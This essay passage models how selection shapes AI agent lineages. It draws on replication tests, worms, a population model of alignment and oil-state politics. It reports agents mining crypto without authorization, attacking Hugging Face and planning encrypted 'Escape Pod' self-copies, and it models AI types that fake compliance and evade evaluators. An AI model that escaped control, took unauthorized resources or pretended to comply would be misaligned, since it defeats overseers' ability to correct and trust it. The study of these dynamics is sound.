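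Theft completely breaks the tie between an agent's fitness and its usefulness to the people who supply its resources, because they haven't agreed to supply them. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (March 2026) reported that a research team affiliated with Alibaba had caught an agent attempting unauthorized cryptocurrency mining during training. Mining uses computing power to earn coins, so an agent that mines on someone else's machine gets the coins while the owner pays for the electricity.

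Crime also attracts police and system administrators, which shortens an agent's life. Suppose a thieving agent takes in $20 a day, with the same $9 costs and $60 per copy as before. If it lasts 15 days, its R is 2.75, above the honest agent's 1.5 even though the honest agent lives twice as long. As with Hendrycks's lawbreaking companies, the outcome depends on enforcement. Defenders would have to stop thieves within about 8 days on average to bring their R down to the honest agent's, and within about 5.5 days to make them die out.

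Agents may also pay one another. In the experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to keep running produced resources, traded them and temporarily supported each other without being told to. An agent hired to check translations for another agent that serves people is indirectly useful to people. Agents that only pass money back and forth don't have to be useful to any person, but a small closed group of them would soon run out of money because they have to pay whoever owns the servers. They would need income from outside the group, which again comes from customers, speculators or victims.

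### Tests of self-copying

An agent with money still has to be able to copy itself. RepliBench, a set of tests published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2025, divides this task into obtaining resources, getting a model's weights, moving onto new computers and staying there. The strongest of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of 20 in their hardest versions. The scoring was generous because it allowed ten attempts at each task. A model that succeeds in only 7 percent of single attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

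The models could rent servers and write programs that spread, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that lasted. The Institute concluded that none of them posed a credible threat of self-replication. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave a success rate of about 60 percent on its self-replication tests, up from about 5 percent in 2023. The report cautioned that the test settings were simplified and controlled, and that a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. That judgement was about the models of 2025, and today's are considerably more capable.

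In 2025, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of 32 AI systems, including some small enough to run on a personal computer, could replicate themselves without human help. This is one of the self-copying experiments that Müller and colleagues cited in their reply to Boudry.

The experiment was much easier than escaping would be. The systems had tools for running commands and access to their own model files, on machines with no barriers to copying them. Copying a folder and starting a program is routine work for a coding agent. These agents didn't have to break into a guarded server, pay rent or avoid detection, so we can't infer L or k outside the laboratory from the result. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is stronger evidence that agents can get past barriers on real systems, but those agents weren't paying for their own computing.

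### Tierra and computer viruses

Programs that copy themselves without serving any user have existed for decades. The ecologist Thomas Ray started his simulation Tierra around 1990 with a single program, 80 instructions long, whose only function was to copy itself. Copying errors produced variants, and when memory filled up, the system deleted mainly the oldest programs. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's instead, and they reproduced faster because they were shorter. Some hosts evolved resistance, and later programs exploited the parasites by taking over their processing time.

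Ray hadn't set out to produce parasites, and programs in Tierra gained nothing by being useful to him. The parasites depended entirely on their hosts and did nothing for them. Tierra is a guide to what unsupervised selection can produce, but not to how an AI agent might escape, because its programs were tiny and couldn't leave their simulated computer.

Most modern computer viruses are useful to somebody, usually the criminal who wrote them, but a few viruses have served no one. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm (a program that spreads between computers without anyone opening a file) that infected perhaps 6,000 machines, a substantial part of the internet at the time. It repeatedly reinfected the same computers, so many slowed to a halt, which Morris hadn't wanted. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008 and infected millions of computers, kept spreading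 for years after security companies had largely cut it off from its controllers.

Neither worm needed an income, because a program on stolen computing costs nothing to run and almost nothing to copy. Its reproduction number therefore depends only on how fast it spreads and how fast people remove it. Large AI models are harder to spread this way because they need expensive hardware, and its owners are more likely to notice that it is in use, but this obstacle shrinks as capable models get smaller.

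### Containment and resistance

Computer viruses and antivirus software have long been in a stalemate, even though some viruses rewrite their own code to avoid detection. Boudry takes this as a sign that defenders could keep runaway AI in check too. He thinks catastrophe would require an AI to improve itself so quickly that it won permanently before anybody could respond, which he finds implausible.

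Müller and colleagues worry more about resistance, which any imperfect control would encourage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of their paper, a replicator needn't be clever to do great harm. The rabies virus, for example, has no intelligence but changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. AI systems and people also need some of the same resources, so a successful replicator would eventually take resources people depend on.

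Another invented example, again with a $3 daily surplus and $60 copies, shows how resistance might look from outside. Suppose defenders catch 990 agents after 10 days on average, and another 10, which hide better, after 25 days. The two groups' reproduction numbers are 0.5 and 1.25. The total falls from 1,000 to about 34 in a little over three months, so the defenses would appear to be working. By the end of the year it is back to about 385, and nearly all of the agents are the kind that hides better. Boudry could fairly answer that the defenders would adapt before then. If they learned to catch the second kind in less than 20 days on average, it would die out as well.

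Müller and colleagues want human control of AI reproduction to be absolute and complete. The arithmetic supports a weaker requirement, which is to keep R, the average number of copies each agent makes, below 1 for every variant. Smallpox, which Boudry notes is the only human disease ever eradicated, was eliminated without vaccinating everyone. But control that keeps R only just below 1 leaves more room for resistance to evolve, because each copy is another chance for a variant with an R above 1 to appear. An agent with an R of 0.75 starts a line that averages four agents, including itself, before it ends. At an R of 0.95, the average is 20.

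The history of computer viruses doesn't establish how fast defenders would learn compared with self-modifying agents, because people write nearly all new viruses and defenders have therefore mostly competed against other people.

### Measurable thresholds

Both sides favour banning self-replicating agents, but regulators would need a way to recognize them. Rana and Singh propose that assessors ask of any AI deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?" They list five properties to check:

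- whether the system can start new instances by itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code carry over from one instance to the next
- whether anything produces variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification
- whether rewards, markets, user engagement or the need to evade removal select among the variants
- whether the system can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots

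Developers of powerful agents would also keep records of descent, covering prompts and memories as well as models. Release would depend on fixed conditions: agents couldn't acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, each variant would carry a signature that its maker could revoke, and the system would have to pass shutdown tests specified in advance.

OpenLife is a useful test of the checklist. Its agents inherit memories and self-descriptions from earlier sessions, rewrite those files, use the open internet and live on a budget. They have also designed an "Escape Pod" procedure, in which the group confirms that an agent's host has failed before an encrypted copy moves elsewhere. The project meets most of the checklist's criteria, but its publicized commercial success was a $5 sale. An assessor who only counted properties would therefore overestimate how worrying it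 is at present. Estimates of surplus, lifetime and copying cost would help to distinguish a lineage that could grow from one that depends on an allowance.

The conditions also bind only developers who accept them. Someone who downloads an open model and gives it a wallet won't apply for approval, and Conway's rental service is designed to supply computing to agents without identifying who is behind them. The signature rule would probably work better if it applied to cloud companies. If they refused to rent servers to unsigned agents, an unapproved agent would have fewer places to run and would pay more for them, which would lower R even when nobody knows who launched it.

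## A population model of AI that depends on human help

Few AI agents can yet cover their own costs, so most AI lineages still need people for money, servers and repairs. Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly for as long as that dependence lasted. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao model his conjecture mathematically. They conclude that even when AI lineages depend on people, helping people gives a lineage an advantage over its rivals only if people give more help to the lineages that helped them.

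The paper comes close to the formal model that Tyler Cowen asked for in 2023, since it includes both human choice among AI systems and payment for good behaviour. It is a preprint dated 18 November 2026. Lo and Zhao disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to extend the model, derive several results and prepare drafts, and that they reviewed all of this work. The main formula is short enough to check by hand, but nobody has measured its inputs.

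### Instances, shocks and repairs

In this model, an AI instance is a fixed amount of computing, enough to run one copy of a standard AI system. Instances in the same lineage share an inherited policy. Each cycle of training and deployment lasts between three months and a year. In every cycle, a self-directed instance spends all its earnings on making more instances, while an aligned instance spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people, such as public-health work. "Aligned" here means only that the instance gives up some growth to help people. The aligned share, f, is the fraction of a lineage's instances that are aligned, and it passes from one cycle to the next.

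In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves m successors and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c). With probability p, a shock instead hits every instance of the lineage at once, such as corrupted weights, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, each instance leaves hA successors through the lineage's own capacity for repair, and human help can add hH more. In normal cycles, people can also reward an instance with extra resources worth a fraction B of m.

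People help an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. At s = 1 they help every aligned instance and no self-directed ones, and at s = 1/2 they are equally likely to help either kind. The difference between the two probabilities is r = 2s − 1.

| Average successors | In a shock | In a normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | s·hH + hA | m(1 − c + sB) |
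| Self-directed instance | (1 − s)·hH + hA | m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

This table does not include the amount of good that aligned instances do. Suppose their service makes people richer, and people spend the extra money on computing for every lineage alike. Both rows rise equally, and the aligned instance still loses c. A shop that pays to light the whole street has the same problem, because the light also brings customers to its rivals. If people don't distinguish between the two kinds of instance, selection favours zero alignment, however much everyone gains from alignment.

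### Alignment as insurance

Selection over many cycles depends on compounded growth, which can differ sharply from average growth. A lineage that doubles in one cycle and shrinks to a tenth of that size in the next has an average growth factor of 1.05, yet it ends up at a fifth of its original size. Growth factors multiply across cycles, so their logarithms add, and the lineage with the highest expected logarithm of growth wins in the long run.

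The model extends earlier work by Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, which uses the example of animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Sunshine, which comes three-quarters of the time, kills the young on the plateau, and rain drowns those in the valley. An animal that always chooses the valley gives its own young the best chance. In a simulation, a group that did so grew from 10 to nearly 16 million in 13 generations and then died out in the next. A group that chose the valley three-quarters of the time reached 174 million by generation 25. (The groups seem to have had different weather, so the exact totals mean little.)

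An AI lineage faces a similar trade-off between growing fast and surviving a shock. In the next table, p is 0.02, so a shock comes once every 50 cycles on average, and c is 0.10. People target their help perfectly but offer no rewards, and the lineage can't repair itself. A restored instance has as many successors as it would in a normal cycle. The last column compares each lineage with a self-directed one that never suffered a shock.

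| Aligned share | Growth kept in a normal cycle | Growth kept in a shock | Size after 50 cycles, one of them a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 98% | 20% | 7.4% |
| 40% | 96% | 40% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 0.6% |

The lineage with an aligned share of 20 percent does best. It gives up 2 percent of its growth in every normal cycle, but a fifth of it survives the shock. Lineages that behave this way end up larger even if no instance understands the tradeoff or cares about people.

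### How much alignment selection favours

The general formula comes from maximizing

**G(f) = p log(growth in a shock) + (1 − p) log(growth in a normal cycle)**

Without rewards (B = 0), raising the aligned share adds to growth in a shock and subtracts from it in a normal cycle. If s is above 1/2, the two effects balance where

**p·r·hH / [(1 − s)hH + hA + f·r·hH] = (1 − p)c / (1 − fc)**

Solving for f gives

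**f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r**

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 1 counted as 1. The term p/c is the value of alignment as insurance, which is high if shocks are common and helping is cheap. The middle term subtracts the protection that self-directed instances get for nothing when people help them by mistake. The last term subtracts the protection that the lineage provides for itself.

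| Targeting accuracy s | Self-repair relative to human repair, hA/hH | Reward B | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

All rows use p = 0.02 and c = 0.10. Without rewards, even perfect targeting fails to make selection favour alignment once hA/hH reaches about 0.20, meaning that a lineage's capacity for self-repair is a fifth of what people can offer. If the lineage has no such capacity, s still has to exceed about 0.86 for selection to favour alignment. Even if people judged fairly well, helping 85 percent of aligned instances and only 15 percent of self-directed ones, selection would favour no alignment.

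Users who prefer a flattering adviser, as participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did, may reward the worse system more often than the better one, which would put s below 1/2. Lo and Zhao exclude this possibility by assuming that people at worst choose at random.

### What well-aimed payment can do

Rewards work differently from repairs because they arrive in normal cycles, which make up 98 percent of the total in this example. On average, an aligned instance collects mrB more in rewards than a self-directed one and pays mc for its good behaviour. If

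**rB ≥ c**

it does at least as well in a normal cycle and better in a shock, so selection favours full alignment. This holds however good the lineage is at repairing itself. Lo and Zhao compare the condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping a relative spreads if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Accurate human payment takes the place of relatedness.

At s = 0.95, a reward of B = 0.12 gives rB = 0.108, just above the cost of 0.10, and the aligned share jumps from 0.04 to 1. This is the optimist's best case because it requires only that customers usually recognize good service and pay a little more for it than it costs to provide. It doesn't require loyal machines or disasters. Someone who pays for a translation program only while it works gives this kind of reward.

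People have to supply the reward, but the model's equation for human growth doesn't subtract it. With these numbers, they give an aligned instance an average of 11.4 percent of its normal output in return for a service that uses 10 percent. People benefit if the service is worth more to them than the reward. When evaluation is poor, they have to give up much more. At s = 0.6, B has to reach 0.5 to satisfy the condition, and two in five self-directed instances also receive the reward.

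Accuracy also depends on whose benefit the payment should track. A landlord's payments for pricing software may track his own profits well but not his tenants' welfare. The condition rB ≥ c therefore supports the optimistic argument where the people who pay are also those who benefit. Elsewhere, someone has to pay on behalf of those who can't, for example through public purchasing or fines on rival systems.

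### Self-repair and growing numbers

Without sufficient rewards, alignment lasts only while a lineage needs human repairs, and a lineage can lose that need in two ways. One is to build its own repair capacity by diverting part of its normal output to backups, spare servers or repair software. Each unit diverted yields ζ successors in a shock, while a unit spent on helping people yields r·hH/c, which is 9 at s = 0.95, c = 0.10 and hH = 1. Selection favours helping people and no investment in self-repair when ζ is below 9, and the reverse when ζ is above 9.

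Just below the threshold, with p = 0.02, the lineage uses about 1.5 percent of its output to provide services to people, but just above it, the lineage abruptly switches that whole share to its own repairs and people get nothing. An observer who measured only how much growth the lineage gave up for safety would see no difference. The OpenLife agents' "Escape Pod", which moves an encrypted copy when a host fails, is a primitive form of this self-repair.

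A lineage can also become less dependent on people without getting better at repairing itself. If people have a fixed amount of help to give, each AI instance gets less of it as the population grows. If hA is 0.01, hH starts at 1 and s is 0.95, selection initially favours an aligned share of 0.13. When there are ten times as many instances, hH falls to 0.1 and the share to 0.04. The share reaches zero when the population is a little over 13 times its original size, even though people evaluate as carefully as before.

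A shock can restore alignment for a time by cutting the AI population. The loss of alignment becomes permanent if a fully self-directed lineage can grow without any human help. With hA = 0.01, the lineage must grow by about 10 percent per normal cycle, because 49 such cycles multiply its population by a hundred and so make up for a shock that leaves one instance in a hundred. AI use has recently grown faster than that, though with a great deal of human help.

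Dilution should affect some kinds of help more than others. Engineers' time and spare chips run short as the number of instances grows, but a software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one. Elsewhere in their paper, Lo and Zhao treat repairs as unlimited in this way. Their analysis of dilution leaves out rewards, although a fixed reward budget would also leave less for each instance as the number grew. If the number of instances doubled on the same budget, B would fall from 0.12 to 0.06. By their formula, the aligned share would then drop from 1 to about 0.38, even for a lineage with no capacity for self-repair.

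### People who leave the evaluating to others

Targeting help accurately requires people to test AI systems, read the results and refuse the cheaper product that failed. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who do this work, at some personal sacrifice, and those who help AI systems indiscriminately. An AI instance faces the average accuracy of the two groups.

If everyone benefits equally from the resulting alignment, evaluating is a public good. People who don't evaluate get the benefit without the effort, so they become more common until nobody evaluates and selection stops favouring alignment. Evaluators can persist only if they keep part of the benefit for themselves, and even then there have to be enough of them. If each evaluator is 95 percent accurate, with p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and neither rewards nor self-repair, at least 79 percent of people must evaluate before selection favours any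 alignment. Below that level, an additional evaluator makes the effort without increasing alignment.

Lo and Zhao treat both habits as inherited traits that spread through differences in human reproduction. That is hard to take literally, since people can start or stop reading product tests within a week. But the incentive doesn't depend on genes, and people who copied whatever seemed to work for their neighbours would probably shift in the same direction, only faster.

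How much benefit an evaluator keeps depends on the fault she is looking for. Customers are likely to test more for faults that hurt them, such as false reports about an agent's work, than for faults that hurt strangers. Societies often solve such problems by using taxes to pay specialists, such as food inspectors, so that no individual has to choose between helping and saving money. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result, but they don't model any.

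### Enough alignment for people to survive

Selection may favour some alignment but too little to protect people. Lo and Zhao write human population growth as

**human growth = g + Λ × [f·b − (1 − f)·d]**

Here g is growth without AI, b is the benefit from aligned activity and d is the harm from self-directed activity. The exposure Λ rises with the amount of AI per person. If exposure has no upper limit and AI can outgrow people even without human repairs, people survive in the long run only if the aligned share f exceeds d/(b + d). If a unit of self-directed activity does as much harm as a unit of aligned activity does good, more than half of all AI activity has to be aligned. With an aligned share of 0.04, as in the earlier example with some self-repair, the harm per unit would have to be less than about a twenty-fifth of the benefit.

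AI's complete dependence on people partly protects them even when alignment is low. If AI can't repair itself and people's capacity to repair it shrinks as their numbers fall, a smaller human population leaves AI more exposed to shocks. The next few shocks then cut the AI population, which weakens its harmful influence and lets human numbers recover. Under these assumptions AI can't drive people to extinction, but this is much less than Butler hoped for, because the two populations may collapse repeatedly.

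If AI can repair itself, chance may decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with identical settings and starting populations, varying only the timing of the shocks. In 52 percent of them, human numbers grew quickly enough to raise alignment above the necessary level within ten human generations. In one such run, AI was hit by five shocks during the first human generation. In one of the other runs, it was hit by only one, grew faster, and reduced the human population before alignment could rise. The 52 percent depends on the settings that Lo and Zhao chose and is not an estimate of our chances.

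Population size is also a poor measure of human benefit. Birth rates have fallen in many countries while people have become richer and healthier. The equation works well enough for a catastrophe that kills people, but it can't represent harm from AI that leaves them alive but worse informed or lonely.

### Penalties with imperfect evaluation

People can also deny customers, computing or further training to AI systems they judge to be self-directed. To study this, Lo and Zhao leave out shocks and rewards and compare four types of AI. The self-directed type ignores people, while the compliant type helps them and loses 10 percent of its growth by doing so. A third type pretends to comply and loses 15 percent, and a fourth operates outside human control and loses 20 percent. Evaluators misjudge a tenth of the self-directed and compliant instances, but never catch the pretenders. The table shows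 each type's growth relative to a self-directed type that faces no penalty.

| Growth lost by instances judged self-directed | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaped | Fastest-growing type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Pretending |

Genuine compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. A weaker penalty doesn't make up for the disadvantage of helping. With a stronger one, compliant instances lose so much when evaluators misjudge them that pretending becomes the safer strategy. Deception spreads here because evaluators' mistakes hurt honest systems, whereas in Harris's model it spreads because evaluators reward it.

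Better evaluation widens the range of penalties that work. If the error rate falls below about 5.6 percent, the penalty has no upper limit, and even a total ban favours compliance. Above about 27 percent, no penalty works. With these numbers, a regulator would gain more from halving its error rate than from doubling its penalties. All of this assumes that pretending is a greater burden than complying. If it were a smaller one, no penalty could make compliers the fastest-growing type, and the only remedy would be to detect pretenders, which Lo and Zhao's evaluators never do.

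People may also lose the ability to impose penalties. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that staying able to manage without AI lowers people's reproduction by 30 percent in normal times, but is the only way to get through a failure of the AI they rely on. The rarer such failures are, the fewer people keep this ability, and the weaker the penalties they can impose. In their example, with a failure rate of 1 percent per AI cycle, people stay independent enough to control the AI if a human generation contains at least 13 cycles. With a failure rate of 0.2 percent, it must contain at least 64. Yearly cycles would give 25 to 30 per generation, which is enough to keep the less reliable AI under control but not the more reliable one.

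### When control ends

Suppose that control succeeds, every common AI lineage is aligned, and people then lift the restrictions. The outcome then depends entirely on the help and rewards people still offer. If they help all AI systems equally, a fully aligned lineage with c = 0.10 and p = 0.02 halves in size relative to a self-directed one about every seven cycles. Seven cycles could take anywhere from less than two years to seven years.

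The decline can be much slower if people still target their help and control has left few self-directed instances. In three simulated cases with 50 cycles to a human generation, alignment averaged at least 0.87 over the first generation after control ended. But selection was slowly lowering it towards 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38, and it took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to get close to those levels. Lo and Zhao set the level necessary for human survival at one-third in this example. People who judged the end of restrictions by its early results would therefore conclude that it had gone well, even in the population heading for 0.20.

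Training can also weaken good conduct. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that learns when to put a rule of conduct ahead of its task by counting how often each choice has been rewarded. Later training that rewards only the task pushes the agent back towards ignoring the rule. If the agent retains all its experience, twice as much experience supporting the rule takes twice as much task-only training to undo. If it forgets older experience, the reversal comes sooner. Building in an absolute prohibition avoids this, but training then can't remove the prohibition if it is mistaken. The paper reports similar effects of memory in small neural networks, but this doesn't establish that large language models behave the same way.

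Brennan and colleagues add that an agent that learns to match people's rewards is aligned only if those rewards favour good conduct. In a badly designed environment, it would learn bad conduct just as effectively.

### How far to trust the model

The insurance argument depends on failures that affect a whole lineage at once. If each instance faced a separate risk, a large lineage would never lose all its instances in one cycle, and Brennan and Lo show that selection would then favour whichever behaviour has the higher average number of successors. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10, perfect targeting and no rewards, selection would favour alignment only if human help gave a restored instance about five times as many successors as it would have in a normal cycle, which seems unlikely.

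Shared failures occur, but people don't usually respond to them in the way the population model requires. When a data centre goes down, engineers restore whatever was running there, whether or not it had been good for people. Withdrawing an AI model is a better match, since the developer then chooses whether to bring it back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But if people shut down a lineage because it did harm, the shock is a penalty rather than a random event, and it could tie fitness to benefit more closely than the population model allows.

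A lineage can protect itself by mixing behaviours only if its instances don't all act alike. Lo and Zhao examine the opposite extreme, in which every copy makes the same choice in each cycle, and find that selection then favours either full alignment or none. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and no rewards, full alignment requires targeting accuracy of at least 0.994, even if the lineage has no self-repair. With perfect targeting, hA/hH has to stay below about 0.006. Real agents seem to fall between this extreme and full independence. Brennan and colleagues note that when agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 took part and some refused. But the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so their choices were hardly independent.

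The model treats behaviour as a choice between helping and growing, but the two often coincide. A programming assistant that fixes bugs attracts customers by helping them, so c may be close to zero or even negative. The model is better suited to benefits that nobody pays for, such as declining to exploit a legal loophole. It gives good reason to doubt that selection will produce much of this kind of benefit without deliberate rewards.

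Selection may also be too slow to matter. In the insurance example, suppose a lineage with the optimal aligned share of 20 percent starts at a tenth of the size of one with a share of 10 percent. On average it would need at least 588 cycles to catch up, or nearly 150 years at four cycles a year. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao show that inherited learning removes the need to wait for a rare lineage to spread, because existing lineages can change their own behaviour. Lineages could then adopt alignment faster, but they could also abandon it quickly once it stopped helping them grow.

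People can also respond faster than they do in the model, where a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Fast responses support the optimists' view, provided that somebody notices the problem and has the power to act.

Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of settings to see how often selection favours enough alignment for people to survive. Without rewards or self-repair, it did so in 2.4 percent of combinations. This share rose to 11.9 percent when shocks were two to ten times as frequent, to 10.4 percent when targeting was much better, and to 36.4 percent with rewards of B = 0.20. Adding self-repair at a tenth of human capacity, again without rewards, left no alignment in 95 percent of combinations. These percentages are not probabilities, because the researchers chose the ranges for illustration and no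 record exists of the kind of shared failure that p is supposed to measure.

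## Oil states and rulers who do not need their taxpayers

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI lineages can lose their reason to help people once they no longer need people's money and repairs. Something similar can happen to governments. Most rulers need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and have to treat them tolerably well to keep their cooperation. A ruler with another source of income has less reason to treat them well. Oil-rich governments have been in roughly this position for about fifty years, and political scientists still disagree about how much difference this has made.

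### The rentier state

Political scientists call a government that lives largely on payments from abroad, such as oil revenue, a rentier state. Hossein Mahdavy gave the term this meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. He observed that such a government can pay for its activities without taxing its citizens, which makes it more independent of them and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers summed up the idea as "no representation without taxation", reversing a slogan of the American Revolution.

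Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and compared the scores with fuel exports as a share of the economy five years earlier. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and the government's previous score. A one-standard-deviation rise in oil reliance went with a 0.49-point fall in the score over five years. For a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45 percent of the economy, the estimated loss was 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm goods did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the income goes to them.

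Ross also looked for the mechanism behind oil's effect on democracy. Governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes tended to be more democratic, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. Accounting for government consumption reduced it by 7 percent, and for military spending by 6 percent, so most of the effect remained unexplained. The link with taxes also faded within two or three years, which suggests that people respond to a tax rise quickly or not at all. Ross quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the region had set off revolts but had not led to pressure for democracy. Needing taxpayers may give a ruler some reason to listen to them, but the evidence for this mechanism is fairly weak.

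Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with its own past. This raises a larger doubt, because oil states may differ from other states in lasting ways that his data didn't record, and those differences could explain why they are less democratic.

### A dispute over two centuries of data

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) around that doubt. They collected records going back to 1800 and followed countries over time. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic, and in some tests more oil went with slightly more democracy. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on natural resources, only eight became less democratic as their resource income grew, 19 became more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

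Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that countries produced hardly any oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced $100 worth per person in a year before 1918, and only four did so in 1949. They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had not compared oil states with other states. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil democratised much more, so the progress in oil states does not show that oil was harmless to democracy.

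The table shows a country's chance of transitioning to democracy in an average year, using two cut-offs for counting it as an oil producer.

| | Oil income below $100 a person | Above $100 | Below $500 a person | Above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made no detectable difference to whether dictatorships became democratic. At the rates since then, a dictatorship with little or no oil would have about a 53 percent chance of becoming democratic within 20 years, compared with 27 percent for one above the $100 line and 14 percent for one above the $500 line.

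Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974. Oil did little for a dictator until he controlled the income from it. Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove this explanation, because the records of nationalization are too poor. The effect is also modest. They estimate that oil explains about 3 percent of the variation in democracy scores among oil producers after 1984, or 4.5 percent if it affects only authoritarian countries.

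Later reviews lean towards Andersen and Ross but narrow the claim. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined earlier results and found that oil was linked to less democracy, though the link varied considerably by region and political institutions. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that this analysis covered 29 studies and 246 estimates. In response to the suspicion that bad government leads to more oil production, he notes that oil companies explore less in badly governed countries, which should make oil's effect look smaller than it is. He also finds that researchers disagree about whether oil harms existing democracies, and some think it makes them more stable. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, describe a similar view, that oil props up whatever kind of government is in place, which in much of the developing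 world has been an authoritarian one.

In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that any curse is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there the statistics are misleading. Oil may have helped tiny monarchies such as Qatar survive as separate countries. Similar sheikhdoms without oil were absorbed into larger states, so they are missing from the data. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner find no evidence of a curse. They also note that Mexico and Indonesia became democratic despite their oil.

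Since the 1970s, oil income has probably helped some authoritarian rulers stay in power, though researchers dispute how large the effect is and which countries it applies to. The evidence gives much less reason to think that a new source of income will turn an established democracy into a dictatorship.

### Why Norway differs

Norway's fuel exports made up 13.5 percent of its economy in 1995, a larger share than Iran's in 1983, yet Norway remained thoroughly democratic, partly because it was wealthy. In Ross's 2001 model, a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. The drop is smaller because the same exports are a much smaller share of a richer economy.

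The timing of the oil discovery probably matters more. Norway had competitive elections, independent courts and a working tax system long before oil companies made their first big discovery there in 1969. Voters could remove any government that misused the money. The state now puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and its guideline is to spend only the expected return, about 3 percent of the fund a year. Norwegians also pay high taxes, so their government still depends on them.

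Van der Ploeg (2011) names Botswana and Norway as successes in *Natural resources curse or blessing*. Botswana became independent with an elected government in 1966, a year before prospectors found its first great diamond deposit. But good institutions can still fail after resource money arrives. Venezuela was a democracy for decades, arguably with the help of oil revenue, before its government became authoritarian this century.

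### Labour, taxes, spending and consent

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, the state and other institutions until humanity permanently loses control of its future. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an AI hostile to people. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people to operate, and ordinary incentives could lead each institution to replace people with machines.

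*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) explicitly compares AI to oil. It argues that if AI could do most work, powerful people and organizations would lose their incentive to invest in people, a loss it calls the "intelligence curse". A government that lives on income from AI would get little return from educating its citizens, just as an oil state can neglect people whose work it doesn't tax. Both arguments depend on people losing several kinds of leverage, and some of these losses are further along than others.

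Workers have leverage because they can cost their employers money by leaving or striking. AI can weaken that leverage before it replaces anyone, since an employer who could plausibly automate a job can refuse a pay rise. The shop trials of 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI is still some way from running an ordinary business without people, though they provide little evidence about office work, which an agent can do without handling physical objects.

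Paying taxes gives people leverage over a government that would struggle to replace the revenue. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and corporate income tax roughly a tenth. The American government is therefore about as far from a rentier state as a rich country can be. If AI replaced a large share of wages, the government would first run short of money and then have to tax AI companies or their owners more heavily. It might then attend mainly to a few very large taxpayers.

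Consumers influence companies by deciding what to buy, and household spending accounts for about two-thirds of the American economy. AI-run buyers would weaken this influence if they accounted for a large share of spending and bought different things than people do. So far, AI agents with their own wallets are a negligible part of the market. The bigger change may come from ordinary companies that let software choose their suppliers.

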